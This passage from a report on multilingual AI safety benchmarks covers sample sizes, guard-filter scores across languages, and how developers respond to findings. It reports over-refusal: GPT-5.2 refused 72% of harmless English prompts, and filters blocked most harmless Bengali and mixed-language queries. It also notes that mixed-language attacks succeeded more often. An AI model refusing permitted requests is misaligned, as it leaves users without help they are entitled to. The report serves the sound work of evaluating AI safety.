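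The quality scores also look odd. Every Ewe item was kept, with average scores above 95%, even though models made more errors in Ewe than in any other language when given the rules in English. Google's Ewe translations may be good. Or the scoring program may handle Ewe too poorly to detect mistakes, and none of the four volunteers checked Ewe. Tumbuka's conversations averaged 0.38%, which could reflect poor translations, a scorer that can't process Tumbuka, or both. Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge that a single cut-off may not suit every language family.

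Repairing the items would often be better than deleting them. Filtering removed 290 Igbo items. At 15 minutes each, a translator could correct them in about 73 hours, for roughly $1,400 to $3,900 at *RTP-LX*'s translation rates. A team that can't afford this should at least publish the item counts before and after filtering, as *UbuntuGuard* did, and compare languages only on the items kept in all of them.

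### How many items are enough?

Even with perfect labels, a score from a limited number of prompts is only an estimate of how a model would do on similar ones. If a model fails on 10 of 100 prompts, the 95% interval for its failure rate is about 5.5 to 17.4%. The Wilson formula, which works reasonably well for small samples and extreme rates, gives the two ends of the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

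Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. With the same 10% failure rate, more prompts narrow the interval slowly:

| Prompts | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.3–21.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5–17.4% |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4–13.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3–12.0% |

Halving the width of a score's confidence interval takes about four times as many prompts. A perfect score has an interval too. GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to *TukaBench*'s 100 translated prompts in Swahili, but a model that gives harmful answers 3.7% of the time could plausibly get the same result.

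UbuntuGuard has only 39 Nyanja items, which is hardly enough to rank models or languages. A guard model that classified about 80% of them correctly could have a true accuracy between about 65% and 90%. With the same score on the 435 Swahili items, the range would be 76% to 83%. Abdullahi and colleagues report that models made the most errors in Nyanja (44%), followed by Ganda (42%), but with only 39 and 74 items, it would be just as reasonable to call the two languages tied.

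Comparisons are more precise when the same prompts appear in both languages, because only the prompts with different outcomes matter. On the translated prompts, GPT-5.2 gave eight harmful answers in Yoruba and three in Igbo. The difference would be clearest if all three prompts that failed in Igbo also failed in Yoruba, leaving five that failed only in Yoruba and none that failed only in Igbo. If the two languages were equally risky, a split that lopsided would turn up about once in 16 tries, so these results aren't strong evidence that Yoruba is riskier.

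Related prompts carry less information than the same number of independent ones. AfriGuard has about 1,000 test prompts per language, but they come from only about 250 scenarios. A model that misunderstands one scenario may get several of that scenario's prompts wrong. The usual remedy is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole scenarios, which typically makes it wider.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of prompts. Ten thousand prompts about American bank fraud would produce a very precise score, but on a topic few Swahili speakers ask about.

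### One average, four languages

RabakBench, the Singaporean benchmark, has the same 1,341 entries in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The team built the Singlish set first and had GPT-4o mini translate it, with language experts supplying model translations and rating a sample. Because the content is the same, a filter that does much worse in one language is having trouble with the language itself or with the translation. These are the F1 scores for four of the 13 filters that *Lost in Localization* compares:

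| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.04 | 82.47 | 84.28 | 83.26 | 82.26 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.89 | 68.82 | 39.04 | 2.32 | 47.27 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.28 | 58.15 | 36.15 | 43.54 | 45.03 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50 | 0.59 | 18.49 | 0.57 | 21.54 |

An F1 score of 2.32 means that WildGuard caught only about 1% of the harmful Tamil entries. The translations can't be the main reason, because Qwen3Guard scored 83.26 on the same text. Yet WildGuard's average is slightly higher than DuoGuard's. A buyer who compared only the averages would pick WildGuard and leave Tamil speakers with practically no filter. (Mustafa and Wu give Amazon's Chinese score as 0.06, but RabakBench's own table has 0.59.)

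The printed uncertainty intervals are also misleadingly narrow. WildGuard's Singlish score has an interval of 78.82 to 78.96, but a sample of 1,341 entries should leave an uncertainty of about two points either way. The team may have calculated the precision of the average across its resamples, rather than how much the resamples varied. If so, Qwen3Guard's 0.15-point lead over WildGuard in Singlish is too small to show which is better, even though the printed intervals appear to separate them.

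Two features of RabakBench's entries limit how a buyer can use the scores. *Lost in Localization* explains that 22% of the entries came from automated attacks on five filters, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because the attacks looked for mistakes by those five, their scores may be unfairly low compared with other filters' scores. This doesn't affect comparisons of one filter across languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* points out that much of the material began as forum posts, which people wrote to each other and not to a chatbot. RabakBench's team rewrote some of it as instructions, but a filter's score is probably still a better guide to moderating a forum than to protecting an assistant.

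A more basic weakness of F1 is that a useless filter can score well when most entries are harmful. About 77% of RabakBench's entries are harmful, so a filter that flagged every entry would have an F1 of about 87, which is higher than the average of any of the 13 filters. F1 is meaningful only alongside the share of harmless entries that a filter flags.

### Harmless requests and everyday speech

Few safety benchmarks report how often models refuse harmless prompts. Mustafa and Wu found that only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks they examined systematically measure this over-refusal, and 7 don't address it at all. In Ning and colleagues' LinguaSafe, Anthropic's Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also more likely to object to harmless prompts in those languages.

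*TukaBench* shows how much this can change a ranking. GPT-5.2 had the lowest harmful-answer rate on the local prompts, but it also refused 72% of the harmless prompts in English and 61% on average across English and six African languages, more than any other model in that comparison. The 72% is high enough to raise doubts about the labels. The harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, and the speakers who checked the judge, GPT-4.1, saw only answers to harmful prompts, so nobody has confirmed that it correctly identifies unnecessary refusals. A builder should have people check the judge's labels on answers to both harmful and harmless prompts.

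False alarms often come from ordinary speech. A Singaporean who threatens to "jump down MRT track" (the metro line) is usually just fed up. Human annotators recognised this, but most of the filters flagged it as serious self-harm. Someone in real danger might use the same words. Blocking the message helps neither person, so a good assistant could ask a gentle question instead.

Mustafa and Wu count 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks as making no allowance for dialect or mixed-language speech, although a great many people write that way. IndoSafety found that models which looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. Another benchmark, CSRT, tested a type of filter that blocks statistically unusual text, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. The filter blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and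 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

Mixing languages doesn't always make a model less safe. Mustafa and Wu report that in CSRT, which combined several languages in one query, attacks succeeded 46.7% more often than in English. *TukaBench* mixed English into prompts in African languages, and harmful answers became slightly less common on average than with the unmixed prompts. The English words seem to have helped the models understand. GPT-4o deflected 26.8% of the mixed Amharic prompts, compared with 43.7% of the unmixed ones, and refusals made up most of the difference. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different baselines, but together they show that a model's safety in mixed speech can't be inferred from its results in either language alone.

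### What native speakers can and can't fix

Speakers of the language are essential for several of these checks. They can tell a clumsy refusal from nonsense, find the judge's mistakes, repair translations that a filter would delete, and supply slang that a formal test leaves out. Amharic speakers, for example, found that GPT-4.1 was wrong about more than two-fifths of the Amharic answers. Paid reviewers can do most of this work.

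Speakers can do little about a benchmark's statistical limits. A benchmark that a whole community wrote still has wide confidence intervals if it contains 39 items, and its average can still hide a language in which the filter has stopped working. Speakers also can't prevent test leakage or catch a mistake that they all share.

Involving more communities can make each language's score less precise. If a team has money for 1,000 prompts and divides them among ten languages, each gets 100, and a measured failure rate of 10% could reflect a true rate from 5.5 to 17.4%. With only three languages, the range would be about 7 to 14%, but leaving out the other seven would be hard to justify to their speakers. A reasonable compromise is to include all ten but publish the smaller sets as a search for failures, without ranking models on them.

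### A checklist for reading a score

1. Look for separate rates of harmful answers, refusals and deflections. If deflections are common, don't call the model safe in that language.
2. Find out who checked the judge, in which languages and for which models, and whether they labelled the answers before seeing its verdict.
3. Count the missing judgements. A few per cent is tolerable if the share is similar in every language.
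4. Compare the number of items before and after filtering.
5. Work out the 95% interval from the number of items, and treat small differences between models as ties.
6. Read the worst language's score before the average.
7. Check the over-refusal rate for the same model and language.
8. Ask whether the prompts include the dialects and mixed speech that users actually type.

A builder can answer most of these questions in one table, with a row for each model and language. If the answers are missing, spending an hour reading 20 of the model's replies with a native speaker will often reveal the biggest problem.

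## Finding out whether developers respond

Suppose a team reports in January that a popular chatbot writes scam messages in Hausa, and the version released in June refuses to. The team's benchmark may have led to the change, but it's also possible that the developer never saw the results and that the new version is more cautious in every language.

Outsiders can look for five signs of influence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

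| Sign | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another paper cites the benchmark | Other researchers know about it | Whether any developer does |
| A developer publishes a score on it | The developer ran the test | Whether a bad score would have changed anything |
| A developer trains a model or filter on its data | The data reached the model | Whether the model got safer outside the benchmark |
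| A developer changes something and names the test as the reason | Somebody acted on the result | Whether the change worked |
| A rule or contract requires the test | The developer can't ignore a bad score | Whether the test is any good |

### From citations to production use

Citations are easy to count, but most come from other researchers. Azime and colleagues, for example, cite *TukaBench* and UbuntuGuard partly to point out that existing benchmarks for African languages are small. A citation doesn't guarantee a careful reading either, since *TukaBench* cites UbuntuGuard but misdescribes how UbuntuGuard was built.

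Mustafa and Wu scored 27 safety benchmarks on "operational applicability", which is closer to a measure of real influence. A benchmark got 2 if a company used it in live work. It got 1 if its builders tested products already in use, released a guard model or designed the benchmark with content moderation in mind, and 0 if it was purely academic. Nineteen scored 1, seven scored 0, and only S-Eval scored 2, because an industrial partner had used it for large-scale automated safety testing.

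S-Eval is at best a partial success for underrepresented languages. It reports a safety score of 46.15% in Swahili, compared with 55.85% in Chinese, but it is unclear whether the partner ran the Swahili prompts or changed a model afterwards.

S-Eval also scored 0 for community involvement. The eight benchmarks with that score average 1.0 for operational applicability, while the other 19 average 0.68. Perhaps companies prefer tests they can run without consulting anyone. But the two raters agreed less on operational applicability than on anything else, with a kappa of 0.18 before they tightened the definitions, so the difference may not mean much. The count of one is probably too low, because researchers usually publish before a developer has had time to adopt their benchmark.

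### Whose tests the developers use

Developers usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, with each new model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all include some multilingual safety testing in theirs. The results below come from the companies' own tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, names the languages in which the company tested harmful and harmless requests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. When testers reached the model through the API (the interface for software developers) without extra instructions, 94.67% of its answers to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests. These are good results, but the seven languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa, and Anthropic combines their results into one rate. If each language had the same number of prompts, a model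 that was 99% harmless in six of them and 69% in the seventh would get almost the same score. There is no sign that Claude has such a gap, but readers couldn't detect one from a combined rate.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 describes the company's Production Benchmarks as conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. OpenAI introduced them because models had nearly reached the maximum score on its older tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that these conversations cover multiple languages and that language models grade the answers. Any Swahili conversations among them are probably closer to what Swahili speakers type than a translated benchmark is. But a language that few people use with ChatGPT may hardly appear, and people may avoid using that language with ChatGPT because the model handles it badly.

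OpenAI's conversations also have many turns, whereas *TukaBench* and AfriGuard consist of single prompts. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that 99.3% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers to single risky requests were harmless, but that the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. The two tests use different grading, and the second figure has a margin of 14 points either way. Even so, a developer that adopted a benchmark of single Hausa prompts could easily miss failures that appear only in longer conversations.

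Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives one figure for multilingual safety, a change of about 0.1 percentage points since Gemini 3.0 Pro on an automated test "across multiple languages". Readers can tell that the two models did about equally well, but not how well, or in which languages.

Reports on open models vary more. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on R1, now an old model, included a safety test that the company had translated into 50 languages. Meta's model card for Llama 4, from the same year, lists 12 supported languages, none from sub-Saharan Africa, and makes anyone who uses the model in another language responsible for its safe use. In *TukaBench*, Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers to 21.9% of the prompts in African languages and 17.1% in English. Under Meta's terms, a Nigerian startup that built a Hausa chatbot on Llama 4 would be responsible for preventing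 such answers.

Reports on safety tools may include multilingual results that don't measure safety. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers an open model that classifies content according to a written policy. Its multilingual test consists of exam questions that professionals translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content. A buyer in Lagos couldn't tell from the results whether the model recognises a threat written in Yoruba.

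### When the developer builds the test

When a developer builds its own benchmark, its staff already know about it and can take the results straight to the people who train the models, but outsiders may never find out whether this happens.

*RTP-LX*, which Microsoft staff built, tied for the highest total in Mustafa and Wu's review, with 14 points out of 18. But it scored only 1 for operational applicability, which means the reviewers found no account of its use in a live service, though Microsoft may well use it internally. Similarly, the abstract by Rastogi and colleagues, whose project Google DeepMind led, describes gaps in the safety frameworks for image generators but no fix to any product.

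Cohere, a Canadian developer, has documented more of the steps between collecting prompts from speakers and training a model. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) presents its Aya red-teaming data, which consists of harmful prompts written by native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino. The speakers marked each prompt as a "global" harm, which people would recognise anywhere, or a "local" one, which people need knowledge of a particular culture to recognise. The researchers used the prompts to generate training examples and trained a Cohere model on them. After training, the model gave fewer harmful answers in six languages, with little loss of general ability.

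Julia Kreutzer of Cohere co-wrote that paper, the AfriGuard paper and Masakhane's first paper in 2020. Cohere's research arm also gave the AfriGuard team access to its models, as Azime and colleagues acknowledge. Personal connections like these may have more influence than published scores, but they are hard to trace from outside.

Developers of the Arabic model family Jais 2 published scores on a benchmark that native speakers helped to write. But the benchmark, which judges answers from government and opposition viewpoints, comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which also helps to develop Jais. The case shows that a local benchmark can get into a model report, but not that one from an unaffiliated group would.

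### What training on AfriGuard changed

Azime and colleagues tested what a developer could gain by training on their data. They fine-tuned two small models, Cohere's Tiny Aya Earth and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B (a Qwen model adapted to African languages), each in two ways. Plain fine-tuning trained the model on prompts paired with suitable responses. Structured fine-tuning also trained it to label the prompt safe or unsafe and name the harm category before responding.

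Plain fine-tuning raised Tiny Aya Earth's F1 score for classifying prompts in African languages as safe or unsafe from 75.5% to 86.8%, and structured fine-tuning raised it to 86.4%. Only plain fine-tuning improved the model's ability to identify the harm category, even though structured fine-tuning taught the categories explicitly.

By contrast, plain fine-tuning helped AfriqueQwen mainly in English, where its F1 score rose from 41.8% to 82.0%, and made it worse at identifying categories. Structured fine-tuning made it better at identifying categories but raised its safe-or-unsafe score less, so developers can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

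The models' actual responses changed too. Before training, many responses to harmful requests were unhelpful only because they were so poorly written. Tiny Aya Earth gave more proper refusals after either kind of training, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol. AfriqueQwen improved with plain fine-tuning, but structured fine-tuning made its behaviour worse, even in English.

The team also used AfriGuard to train a guard model with 270 million parameters. It performed about as well as Google's ShieldGemma 9B, which is about 33 times larger, so a small company in Dakar could afford to run it. A second small model, which detects refusals, scored over 90 F1 in African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored under 70. Other benchmark builders could use the new detector to check a model judge with little compute.

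These results show that the data can change a model. But the benchmark's own builders did the training, and they tested on prompts that Grok had written from the same instructions. They also didn't systematically repeat the training with different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the annotators' corrections contributed to the fine-tuning results, which matters more for anyone paying native speakers. The experiments also used AfriGuard-XL, a larger machine-made collection covering 40 countries that no annotators checked, and Azime and colleagues leave a comparison of the two collections to future work. Training one copy of a model on Grok's uncorrected prompts and another on the corrected ones would measure the corrections' effect fairly cheaply.

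### A change with a named reason

Developers sometimes describe how a test led to a change. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had policy experts read its conversations about self-harm. The experts noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Anthropic then added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own chat product, and reports that this partly fixed the problem. But the test was internal, and Anthropic doesn't link the problem to any particular language.

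Benchmark builders need the same kind of account of how developers respond to their findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which so far records clarifications to the text. A similar log could record, for example, that a team in Kano reported a set of Hausa fraud prompts in May and that the company changed a filter in June.

The Claude example also shows how a builder could miss a developer's response. In Anthropic's seven-language test, 5.33% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers through the API were harmful, compared with 0.47% in the chat product, where the system prompt applied. *TukaBench* tested commercial models through their APIs. If a developer fixed a Hausa problem with a new instruction in its chat product, a second API test would show no change. A builder who wants to detect responses should therefore test both the API and the chat product.

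### Newer models aren't proof

*TukaBench* found that the harmful-answer rate fell between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, from 23.5% to 9.3% in six African languages and from 16.5% to 5.8% in English. In the African languages, refusals rose by 22 percentage points and deflections halved, so the drop in harmful answers wasn't just the result of the newer model being confused more often. These figures don't show whether benchmarks contributed to the improvement.

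The benchmark can't have caused this, because it came out after both models. Its builders used GPT-5.2 to filter the locally written prompts. Earlier benchmarks may have helped, but so may better language skills or English safety training that carried over to other languages.

Whether African languages caught up is also debatable. The gap halved from 7.0 to 3.5 percentage points, but the rate in African languages went from 1.4 times the English rate to 1.6 times. Percentage points better measure how many harmful answers the new model avoids, while the ratio better shows whether Hausa speakers get the same protection as English speakers.

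Separating the three kinds of prompt shows where the gap narrowed. These are harmful-answer rates in percent, with gaps in percentage points, for English and the same six African languages:

| Prompts | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African | Gap | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 3.0 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Adapted | 23.0 | 28.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
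| Locally written | 23.6 | 25.9 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| Average | 16.5 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 |

Nearly all the narrowing comes from the translated prompts. On the locally written ones, the gap grew by about one point, which could easily be chance. OpenAI may have trained on the public English originals or something similar, or GPT-5.2 may be better at understanding plain requests in African languages. The scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

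Some newer models in *TukaBench* did slightly worse in African languages while improving in English:

| Models | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 26.1% to 15.4% | 15.6% to 16.6% |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 | 23.1% to 17.9% | 9.0% to 11.6% |

*TukaBench* nevertheless concludes that newer generations "consistently reduce failure rates". For Grok, it compares Grok 4.3 with Grok 3 and skips Grok 4. Grok 4's low failure rate may be unreliable, because xAI withdrew the model during the study and the team could report only the answers it already had. Still, anyone choosing a model for Hausa speakers should test the new version before switching to it.

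### Institutes, consortiums and assessors

National AI safety institutes can test models publicly without waiting for a developer to take an interest. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise that Singapore's institute led in 2025 with partners that included Kenya. The partners tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. People and model judges both scored the answers. Safeguards and the judges' reliability varied with the language and the type of harm.

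The institutes ran the exercise mainly to improve testing methods, and their recommendations include culturally adapted translations and clearer instructions for annotators. Because the models were open, the institutes didn't need the developers' permission, but the developers had no duty to respond. A government's involvement may still help, because a company that hopes to sell to Kenya's ministries has more reason to answer a Kenyan official than to answer a doctoral student.

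MLCommons has a different kind of influence because its members include AI developers. Its AILuminate benchmark grades each system from "poor" to "excellent", and companies can advertise their grades. AILuminate began in English in 2024 and later added French. MLCommons also supported the readiness report on African languages. An AILuminate version in Swahili or Hausa would let developers compete on a test they already know. A possible drawback is that MLCommons grades models made by its own members.

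In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access that neither institutes nor benchmark builders usually get. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

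Such assessors could presumably find out whether a report about Hausa reached the safety team and what the team did with it. But these organisations are known for studying dangerous autonomy, deception and the inner workings of models, and they would need help from Hausa speakers to judge an answer in the language. Benchmark builders could offer that help and ask the assessors to follow up on one or two reported failures. The assessors could then publish what the company did, even if the prompts had to stay secret.

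### Rules and contracts

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The article that creates this duty doesn't name any languages, so a provider could plausibly comply without testing its model in any African language. Regulators could narrow that gap by asking for results in every language in which a company markets its product.

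A purchase contract can be much more specific. If Kenya's health ministry wanted a Swahili chatbot, it could require a harmful-answer rate below 5% and an over-refusal rate below 10% on prompts that a Kenyan university keeps secret. The university would run the test before launch and again whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. If the chatbot failed, the ministry could withhold payment until the supplier fixed it.

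The supplier would probably be building on another company's model and might be unable to retrain it, but could still add a filter or better instructions. A contract can therefore make a product safer even if the model's developer does nothing. However, the contract protects only that product's users, and a ministry that writes a poor test into it may be stuck with that test for years.

### Showing that a benchmark made the difference

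To show that a benchmark changed a model, a team has to estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing the old and new versions in one language isn't enough, because models improve for many reasons. A better design uses several languages and tells the developer about only some of them at first:

1. Write secret prompts in eight languages and test the current model in all of them.
2. Choose four of the languages at random. Send the developer the results for those four, with sample prompts that aren't part of the secret set.
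3. When the next version comes out, run the secret prompts again in all eight languages.
4. Compare the two groups, then send the developer the results for the other four.

Here is an invented result:

| Harmful answers to secret prompts | Old version | New version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four languages reported to the developer | 20% | 8% | −12 |
| Four languages not yet reported | 21% | 15% | −6 |

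The estimated effect of reporting is the difference between the changes, −12 − (−6) = −6 percentage points. About half of the improvement in the reported languages would probably have happened without the reports.

Establishing a six-point difference takes many prompts. With 400 prompts per group, or 100 per language, the 95% interval runs from a 13-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so the reports may have had no effect. With 1,600 per group, the interval is a reduction of about 2 to 10 points. These figures treat the two rounds as separate samples, but using the same prompts both times usually narrows the interval. Differences between languages add more uncertainty. For example, if the developer launched a product in one of the four reported languages that spring, the launch could explain much of the result.

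The two groups also won't be completely separate. Training a model on Yoruba prompts may make it safer in Igbo, which would make the benchmark's effect look smaller than it was. Holding back results puts the people who speak those languages at risk. If the first round finds that the model encourages suicide in Twi, the team should tell the developer immediately and leave Twi out of the comparison.

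A team with only one language can do something similar with harm categories, for example by reporting the Hausa fraud results first and the incitement results after the next release. It can also keep a dated record of what it sent, to whom, and how the developer replied. If the developer says it changed a filter because of the Hausa fraud prompts, and results then improve more on the secret fraud prompts than on the incitement ones, the team has good evidence that its benchmark led to the improvement.
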